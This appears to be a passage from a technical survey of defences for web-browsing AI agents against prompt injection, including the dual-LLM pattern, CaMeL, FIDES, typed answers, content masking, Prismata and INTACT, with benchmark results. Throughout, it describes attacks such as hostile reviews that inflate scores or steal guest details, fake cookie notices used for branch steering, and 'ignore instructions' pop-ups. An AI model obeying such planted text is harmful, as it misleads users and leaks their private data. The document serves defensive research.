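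dyb points out that even when every address is harmless, the timing, order and number of requests can leak information. An agent could avoid most of this by reading stored copies of pages, as it does in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, because its requests would then not reach the site. But a stored copy may be out of date, which is a serious drawback for hotel prices.

### Safe addresses and dishonest pages

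Address rules don't check whether a page's content is honest. OpenAI says its rule is meant to prevent quiet leaks through addresses, and doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A popular hotel's page can be in the public index, on an allowed domain and among the search results, and still contain the hostile review. The agent may then recommend the wrong hotel, or leak the guest's details with another tool, such as email.

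The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found would probably have passed these checks too. It appeared in search results, so Anthropic's rule would have allowed its address, and OpenAI's crawler could well have recorded it. An agent with a payment tool could then have bought the licence key without putting any private data in a web address.

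## Having a separate model read the page

A sandbox limits what the planner can do after reading a hostile page, whereas information isolation is meant to keep the planner from reading untrusted text at all. A quarantined model with no tools reads the text instead and answers questions about it. In the hotel search, the quarantined model may well follow the instructions in the hostile review, but it cannot send the guest's details anywhere.

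It is hard to return useful information to the planner safely, because any free text the quarantined model sends can contain the attacker's instructions.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed combining two large language models (LLMs) with a controller, which is ordinary software. For a page of hotel reviews, the pattern works like this:

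1. The planner asks for the page. The controller fetches it, stores the text under a name such as `$PAGE`, and gives the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$PAGE`. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$SUMMARY` and tells the planner that it is ready.
4. The planner writes a reply containing `$SUMMARY`, and the controller inserts the real summary when it displays the reply to the user.

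The planner never reads the page or the second model's summary of it. Giving the planner the summary would be simpler but much less safe, because an injection can make the second model repeat the attacker's request. Willison argues this without measuring it, and the second model would probably drop many crude injections by accident. But an attacker can write the page with that model in mind. Willison does let the planner see answers that the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

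The pattern has weaknesses even when the planner reads nothing hostile. The summary shown to the user could contain a link that leaks data or a request to paste text into a website. The quarantined model can also leak whatever the controller gives it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a case in which the model receives the user's private notes together with hostile text and copies the notes into its answer, which the agent then sends out as planned. In the hotel search, the controller should therefore keep the guest's details away from the quarantined model.

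Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let hostile text reach the planner.

### Following the data: CaMeL and FIDES

Hiding the page from the planner protects its choice of actions, but not the values used in those actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A control-flow attack makes the agent take actions that weren't in its plan. A data-flow attack leaves the plan unchanged but alters a value it uses, such as an address or the answer to a yes-or-no question.

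Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The planner has the quarantined model look up Bob's email address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the agent then sends the document there while still following its plan.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by turning the user's request into a program in a Python-like language. As Willison explains, it then checks the inputs and outputs of each step so that data goes only where it is allowed to go. A developer could, for example, block the agent from sending a private document to an address that came from untrusted notes.

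FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also checks data before it reaches a tool, but its planner chooses one action at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets a label at least as strict as each of the originals. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

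FIDES replaces data with a variable only if the data would make the planner's context less trusted. The planner could therefore still see the booking company's own prices while the reviews stayed hidden. It can also open a variable and read the contents, but its context then counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software applies rules such as these:

- An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if it doesn't depend on untrusted data.
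- A message goes out only if all its recipients may read everything in it.

Developers can adjust the rules for each tool. For example, they might let a message contain untrusted text as long as the choice of recipient is trusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or against the ordinary agent given the same rules. In this test, hiding data mainly helped by letting the agent complete more tasks under the rules.

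| Ordinary tasks completed | No defence | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four groups, compared with 42% for the rules alone and 84% for the undefended agent. It did worst on travel. The rules allowed most travel tools even in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent completed as many travel tasks with them as without. FIDES completed fewer because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so GPT-4o accounted for much of the loss.

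Better models can't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES is designed to block payments after that. Asking an agent to follow an installation guide would cause the same problem.

The perfect security score was also easier to reach because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer with a real agent has no list of attacks to work from and might wrongly trust a field that an attacker can edit.

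Labels don't stop every leak either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Hostile text can make that answer depend on a private note. The label check allows the message because the plan never copies the note into it, but the outsider still learns one bit about the note. Paul's alphabet links also leaked a secret through the agent's choices.

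### Typed answers about a hotel

In Willison's pattern, the planner can pass a summary along but can't act on its contents. But an agent choosing a hotel has to base its choice on the reviews. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read the quarantined model's answers, but only if they are whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. Costa and colleagues designed something similar for FIDES but left it out of their tests.

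For the hotel search, a developer could have the quarantined model answer these questions about each review:

| Question | Type | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the guest mention noise at night? | True or false | True, false |
| How strongly does the guest recommend the hotel? | Number | 0 to 10 |
| When was the stay? | Date | A month from a list the developer supplies |
| What is the main complaint? | Fixed choice | Noise, dirt, staff, price, none |

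Jacob and colleagues don't include dates as a separate type. Their calendar agent picks meeting times from a fixed list of slots, and months are also picked from a fixed list.

A free-text summary of the hostile review could include its request to send the guest's details to an outside address, but a typed answer has no room for that request because the software rejects any answer that doesn't match the required types. At worst, the planner receives "false, 10, May, none", all of which may be untrue.

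The developer still has to choose the types carefully. The options in a fixed list must not come from the page, since a hotel owner could put an instruction in the hotel's name. The quarantined model can instead return the hotel's position in a numbered list. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent identifies files by number. They also limit how many values an answer can contain, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

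They built three agents, each in an ordinary and a protected version.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

For shopping, an attack succeeded if the agent visited a product it would normally have chosen but then picked another. For meetings, it succeeded if the attacker obtained private calendar entries, and for bug fixing, if the agent created a file the attacker wanted.

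Typed answers barely reduce an agent's performance when a task needs only a few simple facts, such as when somebody is free. They reduced it a lot in bug fixing, where the planner received the bug's category and likely location but not the user's description of what went wrong.

The shopping agent is the most similar to the hotel search. Its quarantined model gives each review one score for relevance and another for how strongly it supports the product, and the planner uses the median scores and the number of reviews. However, the test provides little evidence of how much useful information the scores preserve. The benchmark had no reviews, so the researchers generated them with GPT-4o. Purchases were judged by whether the product matched the request, so an agent could probably have done as well without reading any reviews.

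The protected shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description. This makes sense if only reviewers are hostile, but it wouldn't protect a user from a dishonest hotel owner.

### The review that makes the wrong hotel look best

The argument for this design has three premises:

- The planner sees no hostile text.
- The answer channel can't carry instructions.
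- A false answer does limited harm.

If the first two premises are true, a hostile page can't give the planner new instructions. Whether they are true depends mostly on careful engineering, because a developer has to find every route by which strangers' text could reach the planner, such as a hotel's name or an error message that quotes the page. Whether the third premise is true depends on the task, and no choice of types can guarantee it.

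Suppose a review of a mediocre hotel contains an instruction for any model reading it to give the highest possible score. The quarantined model returns 10, which is a valid score, so the planner recommends the hotel without ever having seen the hostile text. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception.

The rest of the system can limit the damage. If ordinary code checks the city and the 150-euro limit against data from the booking company, the review can't make the agent choose a 400-euro hotel. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user wants the best headphones under $200 and a review of a $2,000 pair tells the agent to ignore the budget. The researchers think an agent's design should stop this attack. They don't expect it to stop someone from posting flattering reviews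 of the second-best pair, since those could fool a person too.

Using the median instead of the average also helps. If five honest guests' reviews score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, a false 10 raises the average from 3.2 to 4.3 but the median only from 3 to 3.5. This requires a separate call to the quarantined model for each review, because a single hostile review can change every score if one call covers the whole page. The median doesn't help if a hotel has only one review or an attacker writes most of them.

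With these precautions, the third premise seems reasonable for a recommendation that the user will check, but less so for a non-refundable booking. A typed answer limits how much an attacker can say, but the harm depends on what the agent does with the answer. For some other tasks, the premise is plainly false. Piet and colleagues mention an agent that approves software changes if a quarantined model judges them valid, so a single false "true" could let malicious code into the program.

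### When the next step depends on the page

Information isolation works best when the planner can choose its actions without reading the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contained. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 43% to 44% of its banking and chat tasks.

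Websites make planning even harder. AgentDojo's tools have names and known effects, such as sending an email, but a browser agent mostly clicks, and what a click does depends on the page. Many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. An ordinary agent handles this by looking at the page after every step, which gives hostile text a chance to redirect it each time.

### Planning every branch in advance

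Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a complete plan before any model looked at the screen. The plan has branches for situations the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice covering the page or a search that finds nothing. While the plan runs, a quarantined model that can process images describes the screen. Another quarantined model call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns true or false. Ordinary software then follows the matching branch, using screen coordinates that the quarantined model supplies.

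The plans for computer use contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with an average of about five tool calls and four branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each computer-use plan never ran.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in browsers and desktop programs. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. With Claude as the quarantined model, the protected system completed 62 of those 109 in at least one of five tries, which is the basis for the paper's statement that the design retains up to 57% of performance. The protected system completed only 31, or 28%, on the first try.

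The single-try figure is the better guide for most users. Counting the best of five tries assumes that somebody can tell which plan will work, and a failed attempt at booking a hotel may leave an unwanted reservation. Still, the planner affected the results more than the quarantined model, so newer planners may improve them.

Planning once also saves tokens. In these tests, the CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A FIDES version completed about as many tasks in five tries but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called the planner with the full history at every step.

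The plan's branches give an attacker something new to exploit. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Branch steering is a data-flow attack because the attacker falsifies what the quarantined model reports without adding any action to the plan.

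Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped the attack when the code labelled the advertisement as an ad, but not when the advertisement used a more flexible format that could hide the label. Asking other models for a second opinion didn't reliably catch fake notices without also rejecting many real ones.

It is better to limit what each branch may do. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attack set-ups in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Attacks succeeded in 90.5% of them against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the design with branches planned in advance. The tested version of that design left out the data-flow rules CaMeL normally supports, so the result doesn't show how well full CaMeL would do.

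The researchers' own system, COBRA, records which sites and values each branch may use before the agent sees any untrusted content. It then checks the browser's web requests with a modified version of ceLLMate. For the hotel search, the branch that closes cookie notices could be allowed to contact only the booking site. COBRA blocked all the attacks in the researchers' benchmark and kept 97% of the usefulness the agent had without attacks.

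However, COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true or how often the agent repeats a permitted action. Without an approved description of a site's functions, it restricts only which sites the agent contacts. If the user has authorised a booking at any of ten hotels, a false review can still determine which one the agent books.

### Replacing clicks with named functions

Piet and colleagues would avoid most of these branches by replacing clicks with named functions that have known effects. A booking site might offer one function that searches for hotels by city and price, and another that returns a hotel's reviews. The planner reads the descriptions of these functions, writes a program that calls them, and stops. Ordinary software then runs the program on the live site. Page text can supply values and select branches already in the program, but it can't add a function call.

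For the original hotel request, the program could search for hotels under 150 euros and sort them by the site's average guest rating. No model would read a review, so the hostile note would have no effect. If the user also wanted a quiet room, the program could call a quarantined model to check the reviews for complaints about noise.

To see how often this would work, six annotators sorted the 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They judged that a program could complete 699 of them (81%) without any model reading page content while it ran. The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to find reviews that mention a certain problem. None required the planner to make a new plan after reading a page.

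These figures are annotators' judgements about what is possible. Nobody ran an agent, and the annotators assumed that every site had a complete set of functions. Real interfaces fall well short of this. WebArena's forum has 16 functions that programs can call, enough for only a third of its 129 tasks. The zero also reflects the choice of tasks, because WebArena doesn't ask agents to follow an installation guide or carry out the requests in an inbox. Piet and colleagues agree that their design can't handle such tasks safely.

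Members of the same group later built a working agent, Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand, using the sites' own functions where they existed and automating the browser where they didn't. They compared Baya on 581 tasks with two ordinary agents, one of which could use the same interfaces.

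| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with interfaces and browser | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. The interfaces explain only part of the difference, because Baya also did better than the ordinary agent that had them. The researchers suggest that writing a whole program suits current models better than choosing between clicks and functions at every step. Baya's advantage depended on the model and the site. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the ordinary agent with interfaces completed 89.3% of the tasks in a shop's administration pages, compared with Baya's 78.7%.

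Baya took no step towards the attacker's goal when tested on attacks from WASP. The ordinary agent with interfaces did so in 16.2% of cases on average, and the one without them in 25.5%. Few of these attacks succeeded, and the highest success rate for any model on either site was 5.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ordinary agent with interfaces also resisted every attack. On the forum, it completed 91.7% of the user's tasks in this test, while Baya completed 61.1%. A developer whose model already resists these attacks would give up completed tasks for protection against stronger attacks.

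Programs written in advance are also brittle. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". An ordinary agent would notice that the search had found nothing and correct the spelling, but a program might just report no results. Baya can rewrite a failed program up to three times. For each rewrite, its planner receives the old program and an error message, which must not contain any of the site's content. Otherwise, an attacker could use error messages to send the planner instructions.

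### Who maintains the interfaces?

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to write an interface for each site and update it when the site changes, as with ceLLMate's sitemaps. GitLab alone has 1,028 functions that programs can call, and some actions are still possible only through its web pages. Baya's measured costs don't include building or maintaining the interfaces. An ordinary agent doesn't need these interfaces because it uses the same pages as a person.

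Language models could write the interfaces, but attackers could exploit this. A model exploring a live site would read strangers' comments, and a malicious comment could cause it to write a function that secretly sends data elsewhere. Every later task that used the function would be unsafe, even if its planner never read a hostile page. Piet and colleagues suggest building interfaces from the site's source code or from test accounts without strangers' content, then having people review the results. They consider doing this for many sites an unsolved problem.

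Website owners could also publish the interfaces themselves. A large booking company might find this worthwhile if many of its customers used agents, and one interface could serve all of them. The owner of a small family hotel has much less reason to do it.

Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents are better for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for tasks across many sites. A hotel search can involve all three. They suggest using programs by default and switching to an ordinary agent with fewer permissions only after the user agrees. The agent could then read a small hotel's website but not book a room there without asking. Untrusted Content Masking instead lets the planner see the page with only the text written by strangers hidden.

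## Hiding or restricting untrusted parts of a page

A single web page often mixes a site's own controls with text from strangers. On the hotel's page, the booking company's search box, prices and "Book" button appear alongside guests' reviews and perhaps an advertisement. A browser agent has to see the controls to use them, but if it looks at the whole page, it also reads the hostile review. A planner that never looks at the page avoids the review but has to work out every step in advance. A compromise is to let the planner see the page but hide or restrict only the parts that strangers can write.

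This is possible because a page has a structure that doesn't show on the screen. A browser turns the page's HTML into a tree of elements, known as the Document Object Model (DOM). Every button, heading and paragraph is an element inside a larger one. A simplified tree for the hotel page might look like this:

```
page
├── account menu
│   └── button "Cancel booking"
├── hotel details
│   ├── price "140 euros"
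│   └── button "Book"
├── section "Guest reviews"
│   ├── review 1
│   └── review 2
└── advertisement
```

Software can hide the "Guest reviews" branch and leave the rest. But pages don't normally record which branches strangers can write to. The site's owner could label them, a language model could infer them from the page's structure, or software could track which script wrote each element. Three systems published in 2026 take these approaches.

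### Untrusted Content Masking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) treats content as untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it, whether a user wrote it or the owner fetched it from elsewhere. The owner labels each such element. When the page loads, software replaces the labelled elements with placeholders such as "id: review:2", and the planner sees the rest of the page as usual. The planner can click a placeholder that stands for a link or button, but clicking it doesn't reveal the hidden text.

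To get information about a review, the planner sends a quarantined model the placeholder's name, a question and the required answer type. The answer can be true or false, a number within a range, a date, or one of up to ten options. This planner writes its questions as it works, whereas developers fixed them beforehand in Jacob and colleagues' typed-answer agents. It can send at most five questions about each element, and its instructions forbid using them to spell out hidden text letter by letter.

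The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote 100 tasks for them. Half the tasks required information from hidden elements. Three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, apparently because the agents had less clutter to look through.

The researchers also labelled GitLab by hand and ran 41 types of task on it. The agents completed most of them, but declared four types unsolvable because they needed text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's email address. When the researchers let the quarantined model return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without masking. The security of those four types of task then depends on the user spotting a malicious answer.

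The hotel search would probably need this option too. Property owners write the hotel names and descriptions on Booking.com, so Nikolić and colleagues hide these along with the reviews. The planner could still sort hotels by price, ask typed questions about the reviews and open the best hotel by clicking its placeholder. But it couldn't name the hotel in its answer unless the user approved the text.

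*SPIDES*, a later paper co-written by one of the masking system's developers, found a larger loss of usefulness when it tested several defences on the same 28 simulated websites. On the 41 tasks in which the agent's actions didn't depend on hidden or private data, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed 57% with masking and 88% with no protection. The SPIDES system completed 82%, partly because its quarantined model can return text that stays hidden from the planner. The comparison left out the option of asking the user to approve text, which may explain some of masking's poor result.

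### Attacks on the masked page

Nikolić and colleagues tested security on the GitLab part of WASP, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner. Recent models resisted the original attacks, so the researchers made them harder to ignore. They gave the agent a task that required reading the issue description containing the planted instruction, and had another model rewrite some of the planted instructions after failed attempts.

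| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Prompt warning about planted instructions | 8% |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with the issue description wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

The security guarantee requires a correct label on every element. In the last row, a single wrong label left the agent about as well protected as one with only a warning. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that attacks stayed rare because the planner's instructions still warned it about malicious content. However, the test had only 12 attacker goals, so 17%, 8% and 6% correspond to about two, one and fewer than one successful attack in each round. These differences are too small to rank the defences or to estimate how much a wrong label would weaken protection on another site.

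Typed answers can't carry instructions, so the 0% is more reliable than these small numbers suggest. But the answers can still be false. In the *SPIDES* comparison, masking stopped all 50 attacks that used planted instructions. The benchmark's other six attacks supplied false data for the user's task and succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on what the agent may do with such answers. Before each action, the planner writes a short program that fixes its questions about the hidden content and how it will use the answers. If the user asks the agent to copy a review into a product's Description field, the review can supply the text but can't make the agent change the Title field instead. The agent also finds the field on the masked screen, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect its click.

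Across 6,000 WebArena runs, this agent completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for Foerster and colleagues' design, which plans every branch in advance. Letting the planner see the trusted part of each new page seems to recover most of the usefulness lost by planning without seeing the pages. Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks in this test, so they argue that the system is secure based on its design.

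### Labelling a page without its owner's help

Nikolić and colleagues think site owners could easily label their own sites because they know where users' text appears. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules per site. Each rule is a CSS selector, which matches elements by features such as their type or their class, a name developers assign mainly for styling.

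Most owners haven't done this, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules. To avoid exposing it to the attacker's text, they replaced all the text on the page with its length, so that a 79-character title became "[text:length:79]", and disguised links and image names. The model received this stripped tree and a short description of the site, proposed rules, and then looked for anything it had missed.

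They compared these rules with their own, counting kinds of element rather than individual ones:

| Site | F1 | Untrusted kinds of element missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.997 | 0% |
| Booking.com | 0.879 | About 7% |
| GitLab | 0.840 | About 11% |

The last column is calculated from the shares of correct and missed labels in their results. These scores are far too low for a guarantee that depends on labelling everything correctly, though they would be good for many classification tasks. F1 gives equal weight to missed elements and unnecessary labels, but a missed element exposes the planner to an attacker, while an unnecessary label usually leads only to an extra question to the quarantined model.

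In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) hide the whole screen by default and have a language model write rules for what to reveal. This makes mistakes safer, because an element that no rule covers stays hidden. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, their method exposed none of the untrusted free text in their test, while Nikolić and colleagues' labelling method exposed 44.1% of it.

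They also define untrusted content more broadly, as anything on the page that someone other than the site's operator can change, even a timestamp, since a user chooses when to post. Hiding every date and price would make many pages useless, so the software reveals text that fully matches one of 24 patterns, such as a price or file size. It keeps such text hidden if neighbouring pieces could together form a sentence.

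### Prismata

Masking controls what the planner reads, but an agent can also do harm by clicking the wrong button. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence has to understand the page to judge what a click will do, but reading the page exposes the defence to the attacker's text.

Prismata reduces this exposure by judging each control from its path, the chain of elements leading down to it from the top of the DOM. In the hotel example, the path to the "Cancel booking" button contains the page, the account menu and the button. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision about that button, because the model making the decision never reads the review.

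The system works as follows:

1. A model reads only the user's task and decides whose content the task requires. Prismata distinguishes content from the site's developers, its users, parties it hosts (such as marketplace sellers) and outsiders (such as advertisers).
2. For each control, a model reads the task and the control's path, and decides whether the task needs that control.
3. Starting at the top of the tree, a model labels each element with its likely author and what the agent may do with it.
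4. Ordinary software removes strangers' content that the task doesn't need, makes the rest read-only and disables controls outside the task. If the decisions about a control differ, the stricter one applies.

The labelling in step 3 follows the Biba rule, from a 1977 model for protecting data integrity. Under this rule, a trusted process may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted process may not change more trusted data. Prismata's labelling model therefore labels each element before reading its contents, and no element can receive a more trusted label than the element that contains it. When the model reaches the heading "Guest reviews", it can label the whole branch as users' content without reading the reviews, so text in a hostile review can't mislead the model into labelling it as the site's own content.

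This protection has a gap when a stranger's text lies on the path to a control and nothing above it shows who wrote it, because the model then has to read the text before it can label it. Villa and colleagues surveyed popular websites to see how often this happens. The survey covered more than 1,500 sites according to the paper's introduction, while the method section describes 5,664 pages, half from 2,832 different domains and half from recorded browsing tasks.

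Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, only 1,086 (1.2%) had a control beneath them in the tree. In 94 of those (about 0.1% of the total), there was no warning from an earlier heading, class name or similar clue. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which Villa and colleagues consider low-risk because opening a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were buttons, input fields and similar controls.

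The survey supports the idea that paths are usually clean, but the 0.1% isn't the chance that an attack will succeed, because an attacker can search a site for an unprotected place. Opening links can also leak information even if it changes nothing on the site, as Paul showed with his alphabet links. Language models identified the untrusted content and the clues, so the survey may have missed places that a labelling model would also miss.

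### Prismata's results

Villa and colleagues tested the system on WebArena with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent and three kinds of malicious pop-up. The pop-ups offered a shortcut, falsely announced that the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking it.

| Pop-up | Attack success, without Prismata | Attack success, with Prismata | Tasks completed, without Prismata | Tasks completed, with Prismata |
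|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Prismata also blocked every attack in an adaptive test on 20 tasks, where 65% to 100% of attacks succeeded without it. Without an attack, it lowered the task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about a ninth of the original rate.

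Pop-ups are an easy test, however, because users rarely need an advertisement to complete a task, so Prismata can remove it. Reviews are harder because the agent may need to read them. Villa and colleagues also tried planted instructions from WASP, but only one succeeded without Prismata in each of two test set-ups, so the defence had little to stop.

To check the labels directly, an expert spent about 20 hours labelling 20 page views. With every model tested, the expert agreed with at least 93% of Prismata's decisions to leave an element available. The elements that the expert would have restricted may be harmless, but one of them may be the button an attacker needs.

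If the user asks for the best-reviewed hotel, Prismata has to leave the reviews readable, so the planner sees the hostile one. Disabling "Cancel booking" would stop the agent from clicking it, but the review could still bias the recommendation, which Villa and colleagues regard as a problem for the site's moderators. The review might also persuade the agent to type the guest's details into a field that the task needs, since Prismata checks which control the agent uses but not what it types. The version tested on WebArena had no command for opening an arbitrary web address, and an agent with one would need a separate rule for addresses.

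### INTACT

Both masking and Prismata can fail when an outside company's script adds elements to a page. Many sites load scripts from advertisers, insurers or payment companies, and the browser treats any elements these scripts create in the site's own document as coming from the site's origin. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, which instead records each element's provenance, meaning who created or changed it.

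Before a page's scripts run, INTACT adds code that monitors the functions they use to create and change elements and records which script makes each call. INTACT marks anything that an outside company's script creates or changes as third-party content. If it can't identify the script, it treats the content as untrusted.

Iqbal tested this on the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. The browser's standard attribution counted an element as third-party only if it was in another site's frame or loaded something from another site. This method missed 58.7% of the third-party elements that INTACT found, including at least one on 86% of the pages. It also missed over 90% of the third-party text fields, where an agent might type a user's details. The monitoring code identified every script correctly in 24 constructed test cases, but it runs alongside the page's scripts, so a malicious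 script could tamper with it. Iqbal assumes this doesn't happen and suggests moving the code into the browser.

#### Planning one element at a time

INTACT also shows the planner only one page element at a time. An ordinary planner sees the whole page at once, so text in one element can lead it to click another. INTACT first uses a model to select the relevant part of the page, then goes through the elements in that part. For each element, the planner receives the user's request, the element's own text and attributes, and a short record of the steps chosen so far, which doesn't include text from other elements. The planner can only decide whether and how to use that element.

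Software then checks that the element supports the chosen action. A plain paragraph that contains an instruction to click "Book" can't cause that click, because the decision applies only to the paragraph, which has nothing to click. If the element comes from a third party, the software also asks the user before acting on it.

Iqbal illustrates this with an insurance-comparison page. Each insurer's script adds its own quote, and one script also includes promotional text from brokers. A hostile broker adds a note telling AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote, although the user has asked for Insurer A's. The ordinary planner opened B's quote, while INTACT's planner, which also read the note, opened A's.

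#### Attacks and interruptions

In a larger test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 captured pages and told the model, GPT-6 Luna, to follow injected instructions even if they conflicted with the user's task. This setup tests what happens once the model has been fooled, so the success rates don't show how easily it would be fooled in ordinary use.

| Attack | Got past the ordinary planner | Got past INTACT's planner |
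|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to act on another element | 404 of 545 | 8 of 545 |
| Asks the agent to type page data into the attacker's own field | 393 of 546 | 132 of 546 |
| All | 73.1% | 12.8% |

Every attack that got past INTACT's planner would at most have triggered a request for the user's consent. In most of the 132 cases involving the attacker's own form, the planner chose only to click a "Continue" button. It never copied the data the attacker wanted, because it had no access to that data while deciding what to type. The ordinary planner copied it in 345 cases.

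The remaining protection depends on the user refusing a suspicious request. Users could still tire of consent requests, because INTACT would show them in 112 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack. The third party was a cookie-consent service in 58 of those tasks, and in 22 INTACT misclassified the site's own second domain as a third party.

Iqbal estimates that INTACT loses functionality in 3.7% of tasks. In those 40 of 1,091 tasks, a language model judged the ordinary planner's choice of elements suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. The model reached no verdict on roughly a third of each planner's plans, and nobody carried the plans out. Among the 578 tasks where it approved the ordinary plan and reached a verdict on INTACT's, it rejected INTACT's plan in 6.9%.

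Some tasks don't suit this method at all. The planner can't compare values in different elements, so to find the cheapest hotel in a list, it would have to use the site's button for sorting by price. Planning was also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

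### What each system counts as untrusted

The three systems treat even ordinary content, such as reviews and advertisements, differently. For example, the booking company might store a guest's review on its own server and send it as part of the page, while an advertising company's script writes an advertisement directly into the same document.

| System | Guest review sent by the site | Advertisement added by an outside script |
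|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Untrusted; hidden if someone has labelled it | Untrusted; hidden if someone has labelled it |
| Prismata | Users' content; read-only if the task needs it, otherwise removed | Outside content if the page's structure reveals this |
| INTACT | The site's own content | Third-party content, whatever it looks like |

For the hotel search, INTACT wrongly trusts the review, because it trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver, regardless of who wrote it. Planning one element at a time would still prevent the review from directing a click on "Cancel booking". But if the site turned a web address in the review into a link, the planner could follow it without the software asking the user first. Iqbal's attacks came from third parties' scripts and frames, so his results don't measure this risk.

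INTACT handles the advertisement best. A site's owner can label the space reserved for advertisements, but may not know what an outside script will add elsewhere on the page. Prismata can recognise a box with a class name such as "ad-banner", but might treat an advertisement without such clues as the site's own content. Chrome's protection hides frames from unrelated sites, so it misses this advertisement, which isn't in a separate frame.

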